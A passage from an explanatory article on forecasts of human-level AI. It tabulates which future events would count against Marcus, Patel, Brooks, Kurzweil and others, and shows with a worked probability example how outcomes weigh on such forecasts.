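The bet is still open. Recent models are at least close to doing two of the tasks: learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. But the list also includes writing a Pulitzer-caliber book and an Oscar-caliber screenplay, and today's models write badly. If they fail at both, Brundage needs them to do all of the other eight, including writing reliably bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines and biographies without invented facts. Marcus is probably still the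 favorite, though by much less than when they made the bet.

### What would count against each side

Both sides have now made claims that events in the next few years can test.

| When | What happens | Whose forecast it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | AI does eight of the ten tasks in the bet | Marcus |
| By the end of 2027 | No public system does most office work as well as ordinary professionals | The *State of AI Report* |
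| By the end of 2028 | Laboratories still depend on their best people to choose and direct research | Patel |
| Before 2030 | A machine lives and learns continuously, as a mouse does | Brooks |
| By the end of 2030 | Agents still do worse than professionals on a large share of freelance projects | Patel |
| By the mid-2030s | AI has made the economies of rich countries grow by well over 4 percent a year | Kapoor and his colleagues; most of the economists |
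| By 2045 | Machines far surpass people in every field | Allen and Greaves |
| By 2045 | Machines still cannot do the full range of human work | Kurzweil |

Sarma and colleagues suggest earlier warning signs. They think people who expect a long wait should reconsider if AI systems can complete weeks-long software projects on their own, or if AI does more than half of AI research. Models in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the first of these signs may appear soon.

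Skepticism about method has no deadline, so it has to be judged by how human-level AI is built rather than when it arrives. If a language model reaches human level through more data, more computation and the kinds of training already in use, LeCun and the 76 percent in AAAI's survey will have been wrong. LeCun will have been right if human-level AI instead relies on a new kind of world model. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on what counts as new, since Marcus already sees a version of his symbolic world models in GPT-6 Astra.

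An outcome can strengthen or weaken the case for a forecast given as a probability, but it rarely proves the forecast right or wrong. Suppose one person gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 a chance of 80 percent, Erdil gives it 20 percent and a third person gives it 2 percent. If it happens, the evidence favors the first person over Erdil by 4 to 1, and Erdil over the third by 10 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favors Erdil over the first by 4 to 1, but favors the third over Erdil only slightly, because they gave that outcome 98 and 80 percent. Reaching 2029 without an intelligence explosion would therefore count heavily against people who are confident that AI will arrive soon, but would do little to show that it is decades away.
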